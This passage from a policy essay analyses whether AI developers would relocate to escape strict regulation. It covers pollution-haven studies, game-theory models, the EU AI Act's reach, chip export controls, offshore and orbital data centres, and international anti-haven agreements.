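Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008). Across 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986, net imports grew most in industries whose pollution control costs had risen most. For the average industry, those costs accounted for about a tenth of the total increase in trade.

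In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Levinson, Josh Ederington and Jenny Minier suggested why early studies had missed the effect. Pollution control was a small part of total costs in most industries, and the industries where it was expensive tended to be the hardest to move. After allowing for this, they found a clear effect in polluting industries that could relocate easily. In the formula's terms, industries with a high C usually also had a high M or L.

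In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), Rema Hanna studied companies instead of trade and found that stricter American air pollution rules led multinationals subject to them to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. These companies did not favour poor countries. They seem to have expanded abroad more than they otherwise would have, while keeping most of their business where it was.

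If AI developers behave like the multinationals Hanna studied, a strict rule will mainly affect where they put their next data centre or research team, and a government that watches only for departing headquarters could miss most of the effect. AI rules that cause delay could also have larger effects than the environmental studies suggest. Pollution rules mostly raise the cost of each tonne of steel or cement, and a manufacturer can pass some of that on to its customers. But a developer that releases its model three months after a competitor may lose its customers altogether.

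### Models with and without relocation

Formal models of AI regulation mostly assume that developers stay where they are. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that do well, to study users, developers and regulators. A developer in their model can build safely, at an extra cost c, or cut corners and risk a punishment u. If x is the share of users who trust AI and z is the share of regulators who enforce the rules, building safely pays better when

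u × x × z > c

With the values they often used, c = 0.5 and u = 1.5, developers comply when x × z is more than a third. They named relocation as a topic for future research. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which had language models play a similar game, also left relocation out, though it acknowledged that companies may move to avoid burdensome rules.

Suppose that all users trust AI, all regulators enforce the rules, and a developer can also relocate at a cost m, after which it neither complies nor faces punishment. A developer in the model earns 4 from selling its product, so it keeps 3.5 if it complies, 2.5 if it cuts corners and 4 − m if it leaves. It leaves whenever m is below 0.5. Raising the punishment does not prevent this, because the punishment falls only on developers that stay. A government can therefore impose a compliance cost no higher than the cost of breaking the rules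 or the cost of leaving, whichever is lower.

Users can affect whether a developer gains by moving. In one version of the model by Alalawi and colleagues, users trust an AI system only if its regulator has a good reputation. If those users also refused products from countries with weak regulators, a developer that moved would lose its sales, and L would be as large as its whole income. Hospitals and banks might refuse such products because they have to justify their suppliers, but someone who wants the most capable coding assistant probably wouldn't.

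Environmental economists have modelled relocation. In *Competition in Regional Environmental Policies When Plant Locations Are Endogenous*, James Markusen, Edward Morey and Nancy Olewiler (1995) model two regions that set pollution taxes while a company decides where to build. The regions undercut each other to win the plant if residents mind the pollution only a little, but if residents mind it a great deal, each region raises its tax to push the plant elsewhere, and the company may not build at all. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) also cites earlier research in which competition between regulators increased regulation.

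A data centre disturbs the people who live near it, but most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall elsewhere, so a country could easily be strict about the building and lax about the model trained inside it.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

Most existing AI laws resemble the disclosure law or the rule tied to sales, so developers have had little reason to leave. The proposals of late 2026 would change that, because they are meant to slow developers down. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and a slower pace for the whole frontier. The first three mostly raise C, while the last two raise D, which matters far more to a developer deciding whether to move.

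Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days. If a law imposed the same wait once a year, it would cost the developer about $1.15 billion at the illustrative rate. Leaving to avoid it would save only about $150 million a year after the cost of moving, so almost any loss of chips or customers would make the move unprofitable. A 90-day wait would cost $7.4 billion, so moving could be profitable even after fairly heavy losses. A rule that applies based on the developer's location would start to give it a serious reason to leave somewhere between these two lengths.

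Other ways to slow developers down would cost them less for the same effect on research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes cutting the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. The developer gives up future progress but can sell more use of its existing models, which offsets part of D. However, a company that expects its next model to be worth far more than its current one would consider this a bad trade and might still want a research cluster abroad.

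Nobody has settled which kind of limit to use. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how a government would enforce it. This uncertainty gives developers a reason to stay for now, since a company that moved early might pay $5 billion to escape a law that Congress never passes.

The leaders of several developers have also asked for a slower pace, which makes an immediate departure unlikely. According to Parekh, the head of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in backing Amodei's September call within a day. Amodei also wanted an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). The leaders' support is consistent with the formula if each expects competitors to wait too. That support would be much less reliable if one company found a way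 out, or if a Chinese developer caught up while the Americans were waiting. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

A company could also move within the United States. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Suppose California added 30 days to the federal wait for any developer whose researchers work in the state. The extra delay would cost the company about $2.5 billion a year. Moving the research team to Nevada might cost $2 billion, or $400 million a year over five years, and the company would keep its American chips and customers. It would save about $2 billion a year, before any loss of staff. A state that wants a longer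 wait than its neighbours would do much better to base the rule on sales than on where researchers work.

Whether a developer would gain by moving abroad depends a lot on access to chips. Amodei wants to slow American developers while keeping export controls. He wants the controls mainly to hold China back, but they also make it harder for an American company to find a well-equipped host country. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes two options for Washington, which could firmly enforce controls on chips and computing power or bargain over them with China. If bargaining made advanced chips easier to get abroad and Congress imposed a long wait at home, L would fall while D rose.

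## How law can reach a developer that moves, including to sea or orbit

A government can keep some control over a developer that moves abroad by attaching its rules to something the developer still needs, such as customers, chips, engineers or a bank. A law has extraterritorial reach if it applies to companies or conduct outside the territory of the state that made it. In the formula for the gain from moving, such laws raise the costs and expected penalties that a company still faces after it leaves.

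### Customers in Europe

The European Union reaches foreign developers mainly through its market. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems there. It also covers those that supply or operate a system whose output "is used in the Union", even if the system isn't sold there.

The European Commission's *Recital 22*, part of the Act's preamble, explains why. A European company could otherwise send data to a contractor abroad, who would run a high-risk system on it and send back the results without the system ever entering Europe. For example, a German employer could pay a foreign firm to rank its job applicants. The recital is narrower than the article because it mentions only output "intended to be used in the Union". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override it, so a foreign company whose output reaches Europe by accident cannot be sure whether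 the Act applies to it.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers matter only to companies with business or assets in Europe. A developer with no European customers, offices or bank accounts could probably ignore a fine, since courts rarely collect penalties for another country's regulators.

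The bigger gap is in development, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also excludes most purely internal uses, so a model used only inside the company that developed it is largely beyond the EU's reach. The 2026 amendments kept the exemptions for research and development.

### The Brussels effect

EU rules can also change the products sold outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels Effect (Bradford, 2012). Foreign governments sometimes copy an EU law, but more often companies apply it worldwide because one product is cheaper to make than two. If that happened with AI, a developer that moved to a country without rules would still build its models to the European standard.

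In an interview titled *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford listed five conditions for the effect. Three concern the regulator, which needs a consumer market too big for companies to abandon, institutions that can write and enforce detailed rules, and the political will to make the rules strict. Altman's quick retreat from his threat to leave the EU suggests that it meets the first condition. Its institutions are experienced too, though nobody yet knows how well they can judge a frontier model.

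Europe's will to use its regulatory power has weakened since 2012, when Bradford thought other states could do little to constrain that power. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, reported that pressure from the American government and similar signals from European companies and politicians had led the Commission to consider pausing the AI Act. The EU then amended the act, which will not take full effect until 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026).

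Bradford's fourth condition is that whatever the rule targets cannot easily move away. In her account, European rules on consumer goods spread further than American rules on finance because consumers stay where they are while capital can leave. Rules on selling a chatbot to Europeans meet this condition, but rules on training a model do not. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), written before the Act was final, predicted that research would leave the EU if the law regulated it directly. The Act's exemption for development avoids giving researchers that reason to leave.

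The fifth condition, which matters most for AI, is that companies cannot cheaply make a separate version for each market. Siegmann and Anderljung describe the choice as a fork in the production process. A late fork changes something near the end, such as the text on the screen. Tesla, for example, limited its Autopilot software in Europe with an update, without changing its cars elsewhere. An early fork changes the training data or the model itself, so the company pays for much of the work twice.

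| Requirement | What a Europe-only version would take | Would it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | A line of text for users with European internet addresses | Only if customers elsewhere want it |
| Blocking certain answers | A filter or some light retraining | Probably not |
| Keeping certain works out of the training data | A second training run | Probably |
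| Protecting the weights from theft | Separate weights for Europe | Almost certainly |
| Assessing the model's dangers | Nothing, since the same model serves everyone | The findings would, but a fix might not |

Siegmann and Anderljung put the cost of training GPT-3, a leading model of 2020, at about $4.6 million. A frontier model now costs so much more that nobody would train a second one just for Europe. The rules most relevant to catastrophic risk concern the weights and the training process, so they are among the most likely to spread beyond Europe.

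A company can also sell everywhere outside Europe first. Google and Meta have both done this, mostly because of data protection law, and Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reported research that found a general slowdown. When a company delays a product in Europe, Americans get a version that European rules haven't changed, so the Brussels effect fails.

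Few governments have copied the Act either. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect AI Act Inspires Few Copycats* singles out Peru and otherwise reports only Canada and Brazil drafting similar laws. Crum thinks the EU will end up as one experimenter among several, with regulators watching one another and copying what works, which should encourage people who believe in competition between jurisdictions.

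### Obeying the wording of the law

A company can obey the wording of a law and still defeat its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* calls this "avoision", because it falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and sorts the ways of doing it to the AI Act into three groups:

- Staying outside the Act's scope. A foreign company might put a person or some ordinary software between its AI system and the European customer, then argue that what reached Europe was no longer AI output.
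- Claiming an exemption. A company might label commercial work as research. The paper's historical comparison is Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from international whaling rules.
- Landing in a lighter category. A developer might market a tool for schools as a general-purpose model, or keep its training just under the threshold for systemic risk.

These are mostly predictions. The Act is new, no court has interpreted it, and judges may be skeptical of such arguments. Google once argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply because the relevant conduct took place on servers elsewhere. The court refused to dismiss the case, because people had taken the photographs in Illinois and uploaded them from there.

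The paper also cites estimates that making a system compliant could cost up to €400,000. That is a serious expense for a start-up but trivial for OpenAI, so a frontier developer would have a strong reason to try these methods only if a rule delayed it. Lawmakers could make most of these methods harder to use by stating that adding a human or software layer does not change a system's status, and by having outsiders assess risk instead of the company.

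### Chips

Every frontier developer needs advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. American export controls extend to chips that foreign factories produce with certain American technology, so the US government can influence who gets them almost anywhere in the world.

The United States introduced the main export controls in October 2022 to hold back China's military use of AI, and has changed course several times since. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped its predecessor's plan to ration chips among three groups of countries. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. In late 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again by limiting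 rented computing power.

Chip export controls are probably the hardest obstacle for a developer thinking of moving to get around. The United States can attach conditions to export licences. It required security measures before it let the Emirati company G42 buy chips, and it could similarly require a host country to impose the same waiting period on training as American law does.

However, the controls work mainly when chips are sold, and chips already exported keep running for years. Smugglers also get some through. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Huawei and other Chinese companies also make their own chips, which are worse but improving.

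Only a few governments can use this tool. Brazil, for example, would have no influence over where chips go even if it passed the strictest AI law in the world. The American government would also have to be willing to block a sale to a friendly country over a safety rule, but it has so far treated chips mainly as a matter of rivalry and trade with China.

### Citizens, parent companies, investors and banks

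States can regulate their citizens abroad. The 2022 chip controls required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even when no American equipment was involved, and some engineers stopped work or left their jobs. Congress could similarly forbid Americans to help train a very large model abroad without the precautions required at home.

A law could also make a parent company responsible for its affiliates. American sanctions on Cuba already bind foreign subsidiaries that American companies own or control. A similar law for AI would stop a developer from escaping a training rule through a foreign subsidiary.

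The law can also reach a developer's investors. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred Americans from making many kinds of investment in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The rules apply only to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and are meant to protect national security. But they show that a government can impose legal duties on investors based on the size of the model they fund, and Congress could extend this approach to any country that lets developers train without safeguards.

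Banks may be the law's most powerful means of reaching a developer that moves, because most large international payments in dollars pass through the United States. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars through New York for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Crypto sovereignty is partly an attempt to escape this control. It would help a developer less than it helps a trader, because the companies that sell chips, power and buildings mostly want ordinary money and use banks themselves.

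These tools work only if a legislature has chosen to use them. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. People can also renounce their citizenship, and a developer can hire foreigners. Extradition treaties usually cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries, so an engineer who broke a new kind of AI law could live in relative safety in a country without such a law.

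### At sea

People often imagine that the law stops a few miles from the beach. Under the law of the sea, most of which the United States accepts although it has not joined the main treaty, it fades in stages:

- Up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, the coastal state's law applies almost as it does on land, though foreign ships may pass through.
- Up to 24 miles, the state can also enforce its customs, tax, immigration and health laws.
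- Up to 200 miles, it has exclusive rights over energy and other resources, and jurisdiction over artificial islands and most fixed structures.
- Beyond that are the high seas, which no state can claim. Each ship there is under the law of its flag state, the country that registered it.

Thailand has jurisdiction over fixed platforms up to some 200 miles out to sea, but the owners of the cabin off Phuket thought they had left Thai waters at about 12 miles.

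A developer could put its servers on a ship and register the ship in whichever country had the most lenient AI law. Shipowners already choose flags in much this way. Going without a flag would be much worse, because a ship with no nationality has no state to protect it, and any country's warships may board it.

If the flag state refused to act, other countries could not normally board a registered ship just because someone was training a model on it. They could still act against people on land who kept it running. Britain did this to pirate radio stations that broadcast from ships and old forts. A 1967 law made it an offence to supply them or advertise on them, and most closed within months. Radio Caroline carried on for a while with supplies from the Netherlands, which shows that this approach depends heavily on neighbouring countries joining in.

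Under a special rule in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, any country that can receive an unauthorised broadcast from the high seas may prosecute the people responsible. No comparable rule exists for AI, but governments could write one.

The cypherpunks' generation also tried an offshore data centre. In 2000 the company HavenCo began renting out servers on Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast whose owners call it an independent country. HavenCo promised customers protection from almost every government. Britain had extended its territorial sea past the fort in 1987, but it never had to raid HavenCo, which attracted few customers and went offline in 2008.

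### In orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it puts every satellite under some state's law. Governments are internationally responsible for what their private companies do in space, and must authorise and continually supervise it. The state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. A 1972 convention makes the launching state liable for damage, and that term includes any country that launches the object, pays for the launch or provides the launch site.

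An American company that launched its servers from Florida would therefore remain under American law in orbit, and Congress could write an AI rule that applied on board. If the company registered the satellite through a subsidiary in a more lenient country, the United States would still be liable for the launch and would have a reason to refuse permission for it. However, the convention mainly concerns physical damage, such as debris falling on a house, and probably does not cover harm from a model's answers, which weakens that reason.

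The treaty also lets each government decide what supervision means, which allows flags of convenience. Around 1990 Tonga claimed sixteen positions for communications satellites, far more than it needed, and leased some of those it kept to foreign companies.

Police cannot reach a satellite, so a government would have to either order the operator's staff on the ground to shut it down or block the radio links that carry its results. If the staff and ground stations were all in a country that refused to cooperate, other governments would have few options short of attacking the satellite.

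### The projects companies are planning

Several companies have built small data centres on water or in space, or have announced plans to.

| Project | What exists or what the company plans | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nautilus, in Stockton, California | A data centre on a barge, which opened in 2021 | Cooling with river water |
| Samsung and OpenAI | An October 2025 agreement to work on floating data centres | Scarce land, cooling costs and emissions |
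| Mitsui O.S.K. Lines and Kinetics | A converted ship, planned for 2027 | Faster construction and no need for land |
| Panthalassa | Floating machines that run AI chips on wave power | Abundant energy and cold water |
| Starcloud | A satellite with one advanced Nvidia chip, launched in November 2025 | Near-constant sunlight |
| Google's Project Suncatcher | Two test satellites, planned for early 2027 | Solar power |
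| SpaceX | A January 2026 application for up to a million satellites | Cheaper computing from solar power |

None of these companies gives freedom from regulation as its reason. The barge and the converted ship would sit in harbours under ordinary national law. SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission, a US regulator, which suggests it is not trying to escape the American government. No one has yet trained a frontier model at sea or in orbit.

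Panthalassa, an Oregon company that wants to put its machines in the open ocean, is the most interesting case for exit beliefs. Thiel led a $140 million investment in it in 2026. He once gave money for floating cities, so he may well like the idea of computers that need no country's land. But an investor who cared only about cheap electricity could have made the same investment. Panthalassa is also an American company with American investors, which puts it within reach of nearly every tool the US government has.

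The company Lonestar, which sent a small data store towards the Moon in early 2025, promotes space storage as a way for a country to keep data under its own law, which is nearly the opposite of exit.

The best-known plan to escape AI rules by sea was satire. In autumn 2023, around the time President Biden signed his executive order on AI, Del Complex, a fictional corporation created by the artist Sterling Crispin, announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster. This was to be a barge with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, floating in international waters as a sovereign state, but it existed only in pictures. A real barge could not have become a state by declaring itself one, and without a flag it would have been a stateless ship.

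### Agreements against havens

Each of these tools works better when several governments use it together, and governments have already tried this with tax and money laundering.

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinational companies. They expected some countries to stay out, so the agreement lets others collect what a haven leaves untaxed. If a haven charges 5 percent on $1 billion of profit, the parent company's home country can collect roughly another $100 million, before allowances for staff and buildings. The company pays about the same total as it would if the haven charged 15 percent, so the haven loses revenue without saving the company much tax. Bermuda, which had long had no corporate income tax, introduced a 15 percent tax on large multinationals in 2025.

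The agreement forces small havens to adjust, but it worked much less well against the United States, which was powerful enough to get an exemption. The United States never adopted the rules and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied them to its companies. In January 2026 the other governments accepted an arrangement that exempts American-based groups from the main top-up taxes.

The Financial Action Task Force, a group of about 40 governments and regional bodies, uses publicity instead. It keeps a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering and a harsher "black list" for the worst. Banks then check payments to and from those countries more closely. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The United Arab Emirates went on the grey list in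 2022, tightened its enforcement, and came off two years later. North Korea has been on the black list for years but still steals cryptocurrency, since it has little legitimate business to lose.

An AI agreement could borrow both methods. If a developer trained a model somewhere without a 75-day wait, the countries where it wanted to sell could impose the wait themselves. This would remove most of the commercial advantage of leaving, though the developer could still use the model internally without waiting. A list of lax host countries could warn chipmakers, insurers and lenders, as the grey list warns banks.

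But a tax agreement succeeds if it catches 95 percent of the profits it targets, whereas catching that share of the most dangerous AI models might not be enough. The powerful countries most likely to refuse to join an AI agreement, the United States and China, are also where most of the leading developers are.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a way for governments to cooperate without agreeing on detailed rules. Each government would decide what result it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which could write rules, test models and impose fines. The government would audit the results and could take away a regulator's licence. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

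The main example is biological weapons. A government might require high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks cannot make a model useful to someone making a toxin. Licensed companies would compete to develop better and cheaper tests for this, while an expert group checked whether their methods were good enough.

A regulator could hold licences in many countries at once. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators that check facial recognition software for fairness, with Canada, Japan and the UAE each licensing the ones they trust. A company that hires a regulator licensed in all three countries can sell in all three, though it may have to meet different targets in each. The requirement depends on where the company sells, so even if it moved its headquarters, it would still have to hire a regulator its customers' governments accept.

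The scheme partly resembles Próspera, where companies can choose among sets of rules and buy insurance. In Hadfield and Clark's version, though, regulators may compete on cost and convenience but not on how well they protect the public, because the government sets that standard. An exit theorist should prefer this to a single world regulator.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulators that sell their services to AI companies may help those companies cheat, much as credit rating agencies before 2008 gave top grades to bad mortgage securities whose issuers paid them. They hope that audits will catch this and that rival regulators will report it. They also admit that competition could fail where only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, and there are not many more frontier developers than that.

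Measuring the results may be harder still. A government can count car crashes to see which regulator's clients have too many, but a careless regulator of frontier models could have a perfect record for years because no catastrophe has happened yet. The scheme looks better suited to hiring software and self-driving cars than to the most dangerous models.

### The exit theorist's reply

Someone who believes in exit would say that this cooperation removes a valuable check on government. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan modelled government as a Leviathan that takes as much revenue as it can, and argued that competition from other governments limits how much it can take. On this view, governments that agree on a minimum tax are fixing prices, and a minimum AI rule would restrict competition in the same way. This objection does not depend on Thiel's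 fear of a world state.

Extraterritorial rules also bind people who had no vote on them. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank with no known interest in exit, objects that EU rules spread "without democratic participation by those impacted". For example, a Colombian start-up may have to follow rules passed by a European Parliament that Colombians don't elect in order to keep its European customers.

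These objections are weaker for models that could hurt people anywhere, because a country that lets a developer skip safety tests imposes a risk on foreigners, who did not vote for that either. Governments could still agree on a mistaken rule. They could reduce this danger by agreeing only on the result they want, letting countries try different methods, and setting a date on which the agreement ends unless they renew it. They could also let members withdraw, but easy withdrawal would encourage the defections that the agreement was meant to stop. Requiring a year's notice would be a reasonable compromise that keeps the right to leave. With the leading developers only months apart, it would give the other members time to respond before the departing country's companies gained much.
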